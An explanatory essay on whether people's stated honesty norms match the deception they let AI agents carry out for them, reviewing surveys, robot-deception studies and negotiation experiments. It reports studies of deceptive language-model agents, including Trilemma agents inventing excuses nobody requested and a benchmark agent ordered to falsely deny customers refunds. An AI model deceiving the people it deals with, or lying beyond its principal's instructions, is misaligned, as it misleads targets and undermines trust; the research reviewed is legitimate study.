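# What People Say About Honesty and What They Let AI Agents Do for Them

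## What exactly is the gap between honesty norms and delegated deception?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision. They compare prices, answer customers, arrange meetings and bargain, and much of this work consists of talking to other people. The companies that build agents have to decide how honest an agent should be with those people, and researchers have also asked the public. Some studies asked people what they find acceptable, while others gave people an agent and recorded what they had it do. What people called acceptable did not always match what they had their agents do.

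Suppose a woman buying a used car tells a pollster that AI systems should never be allowed to lie. A week later, she sets an AI agent to bargain with a dealer and tells it to claim, falsely, that a second dealer has offered the same model for $1,500 less. People do use AI agents to negotiate car purchases. Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) described an agent from the American company CarEdge that car buyers had used over 10,000 times, by the company's count. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* gives a later figure of more than 137,000 negotiating sessions, also the company's own and unaudited. These figures measure how much people use the agent, not whether it lies.

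The woman's answer to the pollster and her instruction to the agent look inconsistent. Whether they are depends on distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "lying AI."

### Who deceives whom, and how

The woman is the *principal*, the person an agent acts for and takes instructions from. The word comes from law, where it means the person who hires a representative, as Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) note in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*. The bargaining program is her *delegate*, as a human lawyer or estate agent would be. The dealer is the *target*, the person she wants to mislead.

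A company can also be the principal, which makes the word "user" misleading. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents a test for large language models, the systems behind most current agents. It gives the example of a customer-service agent that has information showing a customer is owed a refund, while the company running the agent would rather keep the money. Most people would call the customer the agent's user because she is the one typing to it, but she is also the target of any deception. The same is true of the house buyer in a scenario from *AI-LieDar* (2024), who is worried about defects and talks to an AI property adviser that works for a company.

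Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, borrow a distinction from Castelfranchi, an early theorist of lying machines. An agent may deceive for its principal, deceive on its own initiative, or deceive its principal. The car buyer's agent is the first kind, because it does what she told it to. But people who tell a pollster that AI should never lie may well be picturing an agent that lies to them, in which case their answer has little bearing on whether an agent may lie to a dealer for them. The survey covered this difference by having each participant read stories in which the deception benefited them, misled them, or concerned only other people.

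*Deception* means intentionally causing a false belief, so a model that merely gets a fact wrong has misinformed someone without deceiving them. Intention is hard to establish in a machine. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) leaves it out of its labels because a model's written reasoning does not always faithfully record how it reached its answer. The paper looks only at whether an agent's statements work systematically towards a false belief.

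An agent can create a false belief in several ways, and people may judge them differently. Mell and colleagues distinguish lies of commission, omission and emotion. The invented rival offer is a lie of commission, or *misrepresentation*, because it asserts something false. It resembles an item in their questionnaire in which an agent exaggerates how attractive the principal's alternatives are. Hiding the buyer's real upper limit is a lie of omission, and faking anger to extract a concession is a lie of emotion. True statements can mislead too. A story in the survey by Sarkadi and colleagues features a marketing machine that never gives false information but still produces misleading advertisements.

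Withholding information is hard to classify. Mell and colleagues count it towards their overall deception score, while Taraz and colleagues treat an agent that insists on what it wants but declines to say why as honest. Both can be right, because silence is deceptive when it is meant to leave someone with a false belief, and often it isn't. According to Canadian Auto Dealer, CarEdge's agent writes to dealers from a throwaway email address. That keeps the buyer's contact details from them, but it probably leaves them with no false belief about the car or the price.

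### What people approve, what they expect and what they order

A *stated norm* is what people say is acceptable when asked for a general judgement. Researchers usually collect such norms as ratings, which don't commit the rater to anything. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), for instance, participants judged twenty ways of treating AI systems, including lying to one's own assistant about one's preferences to change its recommendations. Perceived dishonesty was one of the main predictors of how acceptable they found each one.

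Social psychologists distinguish injunctive norms (what people ought to do) from descriptive norms (what people generally do), and in bargaining the two can easily differ. The car buyer may believe that half of all buyers bluff about other offers and that all of them are wrong to do so. Mell and colleagues report that some professional negotiators and ethicists regard deception as "perfectly acceptable and expected behavior", which combines a moral claim (acceptable) with a descriptive one (expected). If dealers expect buyers to exaggerate rival offers, fewer dealers will be fooled, but that doesn't settle whether the buyer ought to try it. They also point out that hardball tactics are common in negotiation and that not everyone who uses them endorses them. A survey that asks whether bluffing is "normal" will therefore collect some answers about morals and some about habits, with no way to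 tell which are which.

A *delegated choice* is what a principal actually instructs, trains or selects a delegate to do, ideally with money at stake. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used all of these methods in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Some participants wrote a rule for every case or gave instructions in plain language, while others picked the example data from which a machine would learn or set a dial between accuracy and profit. In a supplementary study, they chose among agents whose past reports they could inspect. The method is the *delegation interface*, and it affects what a choice reveals. Someone who types "tell him I have another offer" has chosen a lie, while someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" has made a vaguer choice and can later say she never thought of lying.

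Real stakes matter because participants have nothing to lose in an imagined negotiation. Mell and colleagues had people rate seventeen negotiating tactics on a scale from "I would never authorize this" to "I would certainly authorize this". In two of their studies, participants only imagined a negotiation. In another, their ratings programmed an agent that was to bargain for a chance of real money. The questionnaire was the same, but a rating in the imagined negotiations predicts what the participant would do, which is somewhere between a norm and a choice, while a rating in the study with real money instructs the agent.

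Some deception by agents isn't evidence about what people choose to delegate. In the experiment by Taraz and colleagues, a simulated employee tells her agent to "please handle" the assignment of tasks on a project and not to wait for her approval. The agent then makes up excuses she never asked for, so they are evidence only about the model's behaviour.

### Three comparisons

With these terms in hand it is possible to say what the gap is. Fix one deceptive act, such as the invented rival offer, along with the target and the stakes. Then consider four proportions of the public:

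- N, the share who say it is acceptable for a machine to do this for its principal
- S, the share who do it themselves
- H, the share who have a human delegate do it
- M, the share who have a machine do it

The difference M − S measures what changes when people delegate the act to a machine instead of doing it themselves. The best-known result in the field comes from this comparison. In the die-roll experiments of Köbis and colleagues, about 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves, but only about 15% were honest when they set a machine's goal on the dial.

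The difference M − H shows whether delegating to a machine has a distinct effect or whether any go-between would have the same one. It can be close to zero while M − S is large, as Köbis and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. People asked for more cheating from machines than they committed themselves, but with written instructions they asked for about as much from human delegates as from machines in the die-roll task, and only slightly less in a tax task. Accounts for a general audience can easily lose this distinction. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press summary of this work, the co-author Zoe Rahwan says that AI can lead people to request things they would not necessarily do themselves, "nor potentially request from other humans". The experiments strongly support the first part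 of that claim but give much less support to the second, which Rahwan hedges with "potentially".

The gap between honesty norms and delegated deception is M − N, the difference between the delegated choice and the stated norm. Neither of the other differences measures this gap or gives much indication of its size, as two imaginary towns show. In the first, 60% of people think it is fine for an agent to invent a rival offer and 60% have their agent do it, but only 20% would do it face to face with a dealer, because they would be embarrassed. Delegation triples the amount of lying in this town, but the gap is zero because, overall, people delegate as much deception as they approve of. In the second town, only 10% approve, but 60% invent offers in person and 60% have an agent do so. The gap here is 50 percentage points, but it reflects ordinary hypocrisy rather than an effect of AI, since people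 lie just as often in person.

Most of the experiments cited on this question measure M − S or M − H, which compare one kind of conduct with another. The 95% who reported their die rolls honestly showed how they act when the cheating would be their own, but not what they think a machine may do for them. The surveys measure attitudes without conduct. Sarkadi and colleagues compared how permissible people found deception by a human and by an AI in the same job, but no participant had a real delegate to instruct. So the usual way to estimate M − N is to compare a survey of one group with an experiment on another. The act, the target and the money at stake then differ between the two, and any of these could produce a difference by itself.

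N and M are proportions of a population, so the gap between them doesn't show whether individuals are inconsistent. If 30% approve of the false offer and 30% order it, the gap is zero, but these could be the same people or entirely different ones. To find out, a study must ask the same participants both questions. The gap can also be negative, when people approve of more deception than they order.

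### Why AI testing needs to know

Developers and independent researchers who test AI models for deception need labelled examples. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field does not yet have enough cases that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. One reason is that a model prompted to play a liar may not intend to mislead anyone.

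Their labels concern whether a model deceived, which is a separate question from whether it was allowed to. Smith and colleagues use a poker bluff as an example of deception in the full sense, since the player acts on a belief about what the opponent will think, yet no one at the table objects. *Poker Arena* (2026), a test of strategic skill in language models, accordingly awards points for bluffing, and a quarter of its bluffing score depends on whether the model's reasoning shows that it meant to bluff. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of how models come to commit themselves to a deception, includes a bargaining task in which a misleading claim about outside offers counts as deception. This is roughly the car buyer's case. Is an invented rival offer more like a poker bluff or a false statement about the mileage?

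If a test is meant to flag only unacceptable deception by a model, someone has to decide beforehand which behaviour is acceptable. The labels that record these decisions are the test's *normative ground truth*, and deception that they permit is *sanctioned deception*.

The designer of a test often decides whether lying is allowed. In the strategy game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), AI agents announce their next move, and a setting determines whether they may lie. The announcements were false 44% of the time when lying was not permitted and 65% of the time when it was. These figures come from comparing announcements with later moves, so some announcements counted as false may come from agents that merely changed their plans. Outside games, the parties may disagree about whether a lie is allowed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*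 includes a condition in which the agent is explicitly ordered to deny customers what they are owed and to give a false explanation. The company has authorized that lie, but the customers have not and presumably wouldn't.

*Trilemma* presents a harder case because the deception has a sympathetic motive. Two of the simulated employees want to avoid a colleague who has harassed them, and have told friends so in confidence. Their agents read the messages and try to keep them off his task, while another agent keeps demanding reasons. Of 135 agents that pursued this aim, 107 gave false reasons or presented a true consideration as the real reason. Taraz and colleagues call such deception unsanctioned, meaning that the employee had not approved it. That is correct, but the employee is a simulated character who can't be asked whether she would approve, and many real people in her position might be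 grateful for the excuse.

Public opinion is one proposed way to settle such cases. Sarkadi and colleagues ran their survey because, if agents are to follow social norms when they deceive, researchers must first find out what those norms are. Their example of a machine following a society's norms is one that might "do what the humans of that society would". But what people would do is not the same as what they call right, so a tester has to choose between them. An agent that sends the dealer the car buyer's false offer would fail a test based on her answer to the pollster and pass one based on her instruction to the agent.

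## What do people say about AI that deceives for someone?

A tester who wants to base a standard on what people say is acceptable needs to know whether they think an AI agent may mislead an outsider for the person or company it works for. Few studies have examined this. The survey by Sarkadi and colleagues comes closest, and its participants sound much more permissive than someone who tells a pollster that AI should never lie.

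### Machines that deceive as part of a job

Sarkadi and colleagues recruited 810 people living in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and 424 passed the attention checks and finished. Each read five stories about a worker who deceives someone for somebody else's benefit: a manager's secretary, a company's marketing expert, a client's lawyer, and spokespeople for a drug company and a government. The worker was a machine for 219 participants and a human for the rest. The researchers also varied whether the participant gained from the deception, was its target, or read about two other parties. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody compared a machine with a human directly.

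The deception in the marketing story is mild, because the machine misleads people without stating anything false. It works out that most people wrongly think a quarter is more than a third, and uses the mistake to make its company's deal look like better value than a competitor's. Someone who tolerates that might well object to inventing a rival offer, which is a lie. The published analysis pools the five stories, so it can't show whether participants judged misleading truths more gently than lies.

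After each story, participants rated from 0 to 10 how permissible the deception was, how permissible it was to use such a worker, how much they would trust it and how willing they would be to acquire its services. They then imagined that the deception had been discovered and rated how responsible each party was. The table shows the differences between groups in scale points, adjusted for age, income, religiosity and other characteristics. The last two columns compare participants who benefited from the deception, or were its target, with those who read about two other parties.

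| Question | Machine instead of human | Participant benefits | Participant is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the deception permissible? | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.27 |
| Is it permissible to use the worker? | +0.04 | +0.07 | −0.33 |
| Would you trust the worker? | −0.01 | +0.06 | −0.35 |
| Would you acquire its services? | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| How responsible is the beneficiary? | −0.53 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
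| How responsible is the deceiver? | −0.30 | −0.11 | −0.15 |

Only the −0.53 difference is statistically significant. People judged deception by a machine the same way as deception by a human in the same job, and they were no more or less willing to trust the machine or acquire its services.

Benefiting from the deception didn't clearly change people's answers either. People who stood to gain rated it 0.09 points more permissible than bystanders did, with a margin of error from roughly −0.4 to +0.5. That rules out a large self-serving effect, but not one of half a point. As one would expect, the people who were misled gave lower ratings than the people who gained on all four questions about permissibility, trust and willingness to buy, by 0.24 to 0.41 points. But the paper compares each group only with the bystanders, not with each other. It also doesn't test whether benefiting mattered more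 when the deceiver was a machine, the combination that matters most for AI agents. Participants only imagined the benefit and earned nothing from the secretary's lie.

On average, people rated the deception about 7 out of 10 for permissibility. Sarkadi and colleagues describe "high acceptance" but don't give average ratings, so this figure is calculated from their published regression coefficients and description of the sample. This is possible because a regression of this kind always passes through the averages of its data.

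That number may be unreliable because some participants may have given high ratings to every question. The same calculation gives about 7 for trust and for willingness to acquire the worker's services, and between 7 and 7.5 for the responsibility of everyone involved. Participants could find the deception fairly acceptable and still hold all the parties heavily responsible for it, but the results on religion suggest careless answering instead. More religious participants found the deception more permissible, trusted the deceiver more, and assigned more responsibility to the beneficiary, the deceiver and the machine's developers. Participants rated their own religiosity on a similar scale. If some of them rated everything high, that would produce these correlations even if religiosity had no effect, and it would also produce averages around 7. Nearly half of the original recruits did not complete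 the survey properly, which makes careless answering among the rest more plausible.

Careless answers distort the comparisons between groups less than they distort the averages, because random assignment spreads careless people evenly across the groups. But they still make real differences harder to detect, so the finding of "no difference" between humans and machines deserves some caution. Sarkadi and colleagues also warn that their sample doesn't represent the United States, let alone other countries.

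The one clear difference was that participants held the beneficiary less responsible when a machine did the deceiving. This may be because the machines in these stories acted without being told to. The questionnaire may also have contributed, because only participants who read about machines could assign responsibility to a third party, the developers. The sliders didn't have to add up to a fixed total, but participants who could blame the developers may have blamed the beneficiary less. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest in their discussion that people also held the machine less responsible than a human deceiver, but that difference (−0.30 in the table) was not statistically significant.

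The survey reports average ratings for a mixture of deceptions that the machines began on their own initiative, so it doesn't give N, the share of people who find a given deception by a machine acceptable. It also had no honest worker for comparison, so it can't show how much the deception reduced trust. Its useful result is that people don't appear to hold machines to a stricter standard than humans in the same job.

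### Three robots, three verdicts

People tolerate some deceptions much more than others. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), by the psychologist Andres Rosero and colleagues, gave each of 498 online participants one of three short stories about a robot. The journal's news article about the study, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, summarizes the plots. In one, a robot caring for a woman with Alzheimer's disease tells her that her dead husband will be home soon. In another, a robot housekeeper secretly films a visitor while cleaning a house. In the third, a shop robot moving furniture complains of pain, which it can't feel, and a human colleague asks for someone to replace the robot.

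Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100. The caretaker's lie averaged +22.7, the shop robot's feigned pain −39.3 and the housekeeper's hidden camera −74.6. Participants also rated how deceptive each robot was, from 0 to 100. The housekeeper scored 78.3, while the caretaker and the shop robot scored nearly the same, at 62.4 and 60.4. So people approved of the caretaker's lie on average, even though they thought the caretaker was about as deceptive as the shop robot.

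When asked how they would justify what the caretaker did, 64 participants mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing the woman's feelings. Only ten said nothing could justify it. For the hidden camera, 38 people offered one of the common justifications, such as security or checking the quality of the cleaning, and 58 said there was no justification. The news article reports that "most participants" called the camera unjustifiable, but 58 is a little over a third of the people who read that story. Since the question asked for a justification, some participants may have given one they didn't believe in.

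The caretaker's average rating was +22.7, but individual ratings varied widely (the standard deviation was 59 points), so many people must have disapproved, some of them strongly. The care robot is also an easy case in one respect, because the woman it deceives is the person the lie is supposed to help.

The housekeeper is much closer to the car buyer's agent, because the property's owner put the robot there and gets the recording, and the visitor is the target. When asked whether anyone else had been deceptive, 111 participants named the owner or manager, and only 32 thought the robot had acted alone. The shop robot is an exception to the news article's claim that people usually blame third parties for unacceptable deceptions. Participants disapproved of its feigned pain, but three-quarters of them named no other deceiver. They seem to have blamed a human mainly when a human had something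 to gain.

That seems to conflict with the survey of working machines, where people held the beneficiary less responsible if the deceiver was a machine, but the two studies measured different things. Rosero and colleagues had no human housekeeper for comparison, so their results can't show whether people would have judged the owner more harshly for using a human spy. Most people could also consider an owner a deceiver and still blame him less than if his accomplice had been human.

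People accepted the outright lie and condemned the concealment, which rules out a simple ranking by form in which a false statement is worse than keeping something quiet. The ratings don't establish that people object to deception for an owner's benefit as such. The three stories differ in many ways at once, and secret filming in a house is an invasion of privacy whoever profits from it.

### When people call a lie ethical

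Psychologists have studied this pattern for longer in humans than in robots. In *Community standards of deception*, the behavioural scientist Emma Levine proposes that people think deception is ethical, and want others to deceive them, when they believe it prevents unnecessary harm.

According to Chicago Booth Review, the magazine of the business school where Levine works, what counts as "unnecessary" depends on how much pain the truth would cause and how valuable it would be to the listener in the long run. Most people don't think hurt feelings alone justify a lie. For example, a colleague can't do anything about a badly fitting suit two minutes before his presentation, but he could have changed if someone had told him at home that morning.

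In one of Levine's experiments, a manager has a list of employees who will lose their jobs within a month, and one of them drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask for news. Just under 23% of participants said the manager could lie, but 52% said so when the employee was getting married the next day. The employee will need the truth eventually, but hearing it on Friday would spoil the wedding and gain her nothing.

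The ordinary Friday is more useful than the wedding for understanding agents because it resembles deception for a principal, although Levine didn't set it up to study that. The manager is carrying out a company's plan, and an employee with no wedding to protect has little reason to want a lie. More than three-quarters of participants would not accept the lie in this case, and only a bare majority accepted it when there was a wedding.

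Levine derived eight "community standards" from such cases, situations in which most of her participants thought it ethical to lie. They cover people who are emotionally fragile, close to death or likely to be confused by the truth, and people who would otherwise lose face in public or be distracted from something important. They also cover matters that are trivial, that are subjective, or that the listener can do nothing about. The robot caretaker's lie fits several of these standards, which may be why participants liked it, but the car buyer's invented offer fits none. The dealer isn't emotionally fragile, the sum at stake isn't trivial, and he would act differently if he knew there was no second offer.

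People may find a lie sympathetic even if it is missing from Levine's list. The invented excuses in *Trilemma*, for example, protected two harassed employees rather than the man who heard them, so a rule about sparing the listener hardly applies.

In other work, Levine separated lying from selfishness, which usually occur together. Her *Are liars ethical?* reports three studies in which participants judged people who lied to help others more moral than people who told the truth. One of the studies compared altruistic lies with selfish truths. In Wharton's *Is Every Sin a Lie Maybe Not* (2014), she concludes that people who tell others not to lie to them are mostly asking them not to be too selfish.

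It isn't obvious how this applies to a delegate. An agent that lies for its principal gains nothing, so on its own it looks more like the altruistic liar than the selfish one, but the principal gains at the target's expense. Whether people see loyalty or greed may depend on whether they think of the agent or the principal as the liar. This could help explain why the studies of machines disagree. The survey stories describe workers doing what their jobs require, and Sarkadi and colleagues suspect that participants judged them by how well they did their duty. The hidden camera led people to think of the owner. Neither study tested this explanation, but an experiment could, by telling the same story with the focus on either the agent or the principal.

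People's answers may also depend on whether they imagine telling the lie or being told it. According to Levine, much of the research finds that people who tell lies think them acceptable while people who hear them disagree. She found an exception when the truth would cause unnecessary harm, meaning that it would hurt a lot at the time and be of little use later. She asked some participants to answer as the liar, others as the person lied to or as an outside judge, and a majority of each group endorsed deception in such cases. A car buyer and a dealer are unlikely to agree like this about an invented offer. A survey that asks people to imagine having an agent may therefore get more lenient answers than one that asks them to imagine dealing with someone else's, although the survey of working machines found no clear difference of this kind.

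Levine says in an interview that a kind lie can make people more confident that the liar will help them, but that any lie makes them less likely to believe what the liar tells them afterwards. People who approve of the caretaker robot's lie might therefore still hesitate to rely on it for information about their own health.

### What the public consultations asked

The companies that build agents have recently taken part in larger exercises to find out what the public wants. Two of these exercises were specifically about agents.

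The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI for developers and policymakers, runs an international survey series called Global Dialogues. It designed the sixth round to explore how far people trust agents and which trade-offs they would accept. Its announcement, *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, describes the goal of finding the boundaries of acceptable delegation. About 1,000 people from around 70 countries took part, according to the organization's reply to a reader.

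*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, mostly covers how much control people want over AI agents. Around eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as handling money, even if asking made the agents slower. Among people who use AI every day at work, 94% wanted a human to step in when it makes a mistake. Three-quarters thought automatic refunds for financial errors caused by AI were very important, and most respondents placed the main responsibility on the companies that build the systems. The organization cautioned, when discussing a later round, that the survey is a structured dialogue and not a nationally representative poll, so these percentages don't describe any one country.

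In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held the Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents with 503 people from the United States and India, in collaboration with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The forum used Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample receives balanced briefing material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. The method aims to find out what people think after they have had a chance to consider a subject. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks and wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to those uses if the agent had to get approval before finalizing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

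Neither the Collective Intelligence Project's summary nor the accounts from Stanford and Meta report a finding on whether an agent may deceive a third party for its user. The main findings in the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, an overview of seven rounds with more than 6,000 people, range from trust in chatbots to AI companions and jobs, but don't address this question either. These consultations are mostly about protecting the user from an agent that spends her money wrongly or acts without asking. They cover the people the agent talks to much less.

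The wish for permission has some bearing on deception. The agents in *Trilemma* invented excuses that nobody had asked for, which most of these respondents would presumably dislike in any serious matter. But permission comes from the principal. If the car buyer's agent asks her whether it may invent a rival offer and she agrees, it has done everything that eight in ten respondents wanted, even though the dealer is still deceived.

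Two findings do concern the person on the other side of the interaction. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants consistently gave priority to being told when they are interacting with an AI agent. An agent that passes itself off as human would violate that priority, whoever it works for. In a June 2026 poll, Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 73.7% of 1,000 respondents said that a campaign should always disclose its use of AI to write messages. Here the campaign is the principal and the voter is the possible target. Both results cover only the disclosure of AI, so a bargaining agent could state that it is a machine and still make up a rival offer.

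Other polls ask which tasks people would hand over to AI. YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026) asked 1,082 US adult citizens about uses that included investment advice, medical diagnosis and instructions for making weapons. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing friendship with an AI chatbot*, 28% of Americans said they definitely or probably would let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase for them without human oversight, among the highest figures for any task listed. In the same poll, 55% said they definitely would not let AI represent them in a legal dispute. The 28% figure doesn't show what people would let an AI say while negotiating. Some may expect it to bluff, and others may never have thought about it.

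### "Never deceive" or "it depends"

People endorse honesty in terms that sound absolute, and they aren't necessarily being insincere. *Unconditional Honesty* (2023) describes how people readily justify particular lies, and tell them, especially when they think a lie prevents harm. It also describes their support for honesty as a policy to follow in all circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with these exceptions.

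So it matters how general the question is. People asked whether AI should be honest, as a policy, will probably say that it should. But when a researcher asks about a particular act, such as deceiving a frightened woman with Alzheimer's disease, the average answer leans towards approval. The same person could give both answers, so it would be a mistake to treat the first as a complete statement of her views. She may not have had any exceptions in mind when she gave it.

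There is still reason to take the general answer seriously. A developer who permits such lies sets a policy for a very large number of conversations, whereas a caretaker's lie affects one patient. People who approve of a single lie might reject the policy, since they can't check each case and the machine may be wrong about who is fragile. None of these studies asked participants to approve a rule that a machine would apply across many cases, which is what a developer has to write.

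Evidence about particular cases, though, suggests that the public accepts AI deception only under certain conditions. The best-supported condition is that the deception spares the target pointless pain. Levine found this repeatedly for lies between humans, and the care robot case suggests that people apply the same condition to machines. The support for a second possible condition, that the deception is part of the agent's job, is weaker because it comes from a survey with questionable averages and at least one very mild story. People also firmly want to know when they are dealing with a machine.

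None of this settles what people think of an agent that tells a profitable lie to a stranger. The car buyer's invented offer is no kindness to the dealer, but it is far less sinister than a hidden camera, and many people regard bluffing as part of haggling. In their questionnaire, Mell and colleagues ask people directly which tactics of this sort they would authorize.

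## Do people approve of more deception when an agent will negotiate for them?

People approved of slightly more deception when an agent would negotiate for them in the largest of three experiments by Mell and colleagues, but a smaller experiment of the same kind couldn't confirm this. In both, Americans imagined an important negotiation, such as buying a car or a house. Some imagined bargaining in person and others imagined programming an agent to do it, and everyone then rated the same list of tactics. On a scale from 1 to 7, the people with an agent were about 0.3 points more willing to deceive. The meaning of this difference depends a good deal on the list, which counts some fairly innocent behaviour as deception.

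### Seventeen ways to bargain

Mell and colleagues adapted their list of tactics, the Agent Negotiation Tactics Inventory, from an older questionnaire about inappropriate tactics between human negotiators. They reworded it for agents and added items about displays of emotion. They think of people's answers to the 17 items as a simple programming language. The answers limit how an agent may behave while bargaining but don't specify which offers it should make or accept.

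The items fall into five groups. The table gives an example of each and the average ratings in the three experiments, which had 741, 173 and 190 participants. For the first two experiments, the averages combine people who had an agent with people who didn't.

| Group of tactics | Items | Example | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | 3 | Opening with a demand far above what the principal hopes to get | 5.18 | 5.23 | 4.96 |
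| Withholding | 3 | Hiding the principal's real bottom line | 5.09 | 5.12 | 5.19 |
| Positive emotion | 4 | Giving the impression of caring about the opponent's welfare | 4.87 | 5.14 | 5.23 |
| Misrepresentation | 3 | Exaggerating how attractive the principal's alternatives are | 3.69 | 3.54 | 3.77 |
| Negative emotion | 4 | Expressing anger to extract concessions | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.72 |

On average, people were as willing to hide a bottom line as to open with an outrageous demand, but they leaned against saying anything false or faking anger, rating both below the scale's midpoint of 4. The gap between withholding and misrepresentation was at least 1.4 points in every study, several times larger than the difference an agent made. Participants in the robot stories showed the opposite pattern, accepting a lie and condemning a hidden camera, but secretly filming a visitor is a much more serious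 kind of concealment than keeping quiet about a price.

The car buyer's lie goes a little further than the table's example of misrepresentation, because she invents a second offer instead of exaggerating a real one. So people may have been less willing to authorize her lie than the averages of 3.5 to 3.8 suggest.

For most of their analysis, Mell and colleagues average the ten items on misrepresentation, withholding and negative emotion into a single deception score. They justify this partly with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions. Alpha was 0.88 or 0.89 for the ten items, out of a maximum of 1. Alpha rises with the number of questions, though, and ten items reach 0.88 when the average correlation between them is only about 0.42. The figure shows that people who are unusually willing to lie also tend to be unusually willing to hide things, but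 people can still find one more acceptable than the other, as the table shows they do.

The score also includes some behaviour that need not mislead anyone, such as keeping quiet about the principal's priorities unless the opponent brings them up. It leaves out some behaviour that probably does mislead, such as getting the opponent to think the agent likes him personally, which is classed as positive emotion, and pretending to be in no hurry, which is classed as tough bargaining. People rated both groups at around 5, so a score that included their misleading items would probably have shown more willingness to deceive.

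### Bargaining in person or through an agent

For Study 1, Mell and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. They dropped 159 who answered a question about their education that the instructions had told them to skip. The remaining 741 rated their experience at "negotiating good deals/prices" from 1 (novice) to 7 (expert), averaging just under 4. They then imagined the negotiation, either with or without an agent, and rated the tactics.

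The average deception score was 4.17 for people with an agent and 3.86 for people who would do their own bargaining. A difference of that size would be very unlikely if the agent had no effect (p = 0.001). To judge whether it is large, one can divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from one another. The standard deviations in the two groups were 1.29 and 1.22, or about 1.26 when pooled, which gives

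(4.17 − 3.86) / 1.26 ≈ 0.25.

Having an agent therefore raised the average score by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the agent group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People's attitudes to deception in bargaining vary widely, and whether they have an agent explains very little of that variation.

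Having an agent increased willingness to deceive more among inexperienced negotiators. When people imagined bargaining in person, those with more experience were more willing to deceive, but among people with an agent, novices were nearly as willing as experts. The published coefficients imply that an agent raised willingness by roughly half a point for someone who rated her experience at 2.5, but only about a tenth of a point for someone at 5.4.

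In *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (Blumenthal, 2020), a University of Southern California news article, Gale Lucas, one of the researchers, suggests that inexperienced people may lack confidence in using these tactics or feel uncomfortable with them, but "have no problem programming an agent to do that". A novice who lacks confidence may see nothing wrong with bluffing, in which case an agent makes up for her lack of skill. If she feels bad about bluffing, an agent may be letting her avoid that feeling. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations because it covers only what people would authorize.

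Part of the difference could also come from the wording. The published items all begin with "Agent", and people rate what they would authorize. This wording is natural for someone else's conduct but odd for one's own. Mell and colleagues don't print a separate version for the people who imagined bargaining in person, so it is hard to tell how closely the two sets of questions matched.

A larger problem for anyone studying lying is that the comparison uses only the combined score. A rise of 0.31 in an average of ten items is a total of 3.1 points. People could have become about a third of a point more willing to use every tactic, or a whole point more willing to use the three withholding tactics and no more willing to lie. Study 1 is evidence that people are more comfortable with a mixture of secrecy, lying and feigned anger when an agent is responsible for it, but it doesn't establish that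 they are more comfortable with the lying.

### A second study that was too small

Study 2 repeated the comparison with fewer people. Mell and colleagues recruited 251 and kept the 173 who passed the attention check. The average deception score was again higher with an agent (4.00) than without one (3.74), but this time the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

The study was unlikely to detect an effect as small as the one in Study 1, so this result shouldn't be read as a failure to replicate. A study's power is its chance of finding a significant result when an effect is real. With 173 people in two equal groups, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.15 standard deviations. The Study 1 effect of 0.25 is therefore about 1.6 standard errors from zero, and a result needs to be nearly 2 standard errors away to count as significant. This means the study had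 only about 37% power to detect an effect of that size. To reach the conventional 80%, the researchers would have needed around 515 people. They had chosen the sample size to detect the correlation between experience and deception that they had found in Study 1.

The two estimates are very similar. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined difference of about 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.14 to 0.46. This is reasonable evidence for a small effect, but nearly all of it comes from Study 1.

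The evidence about novices is weaker. The difference between novices and experts was barely significant in Study 1 (p = 0.04) and was not significant in Study 2 (p = 0.17). Study 2 also casts doubt on the idea that experience stops mattering once people have an agent. Among participants with an agent, the standardized coefficient for experience was 0.20, close to the 0.23 found in Study 1 among people bargaining for themselves. The Study 2 coefficient narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but the group was small.

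Popular accounts have made this result sound more certain than it is. Young (2020), in *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics*, an article for the British Psychological Society, reports the difference between the groups in Study 1 but doesn't mention that the same comparison in Study 2 was inconclusive. According to the article, Study 2 found that people with more negative experiences of negotiating were more willing to deceive.

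In Study 2, Mell and colleagues asked participants whether their past negotiations had been nasty or nice, competitive or cooperative, and so on. More experienced negotiators described theirs as more pleasant (a correlation of 0.51), which contradicted the researchers' suspicion that experienced people endorse more deception because they have been through more unpleasant negotiations. On its own, the pleasantness of past negotiations had almost no correlation with the deception score (−0.05). But after the researchers adjusted for experience, people who remembered their negotiations as less pleasant were more willing to deceive.

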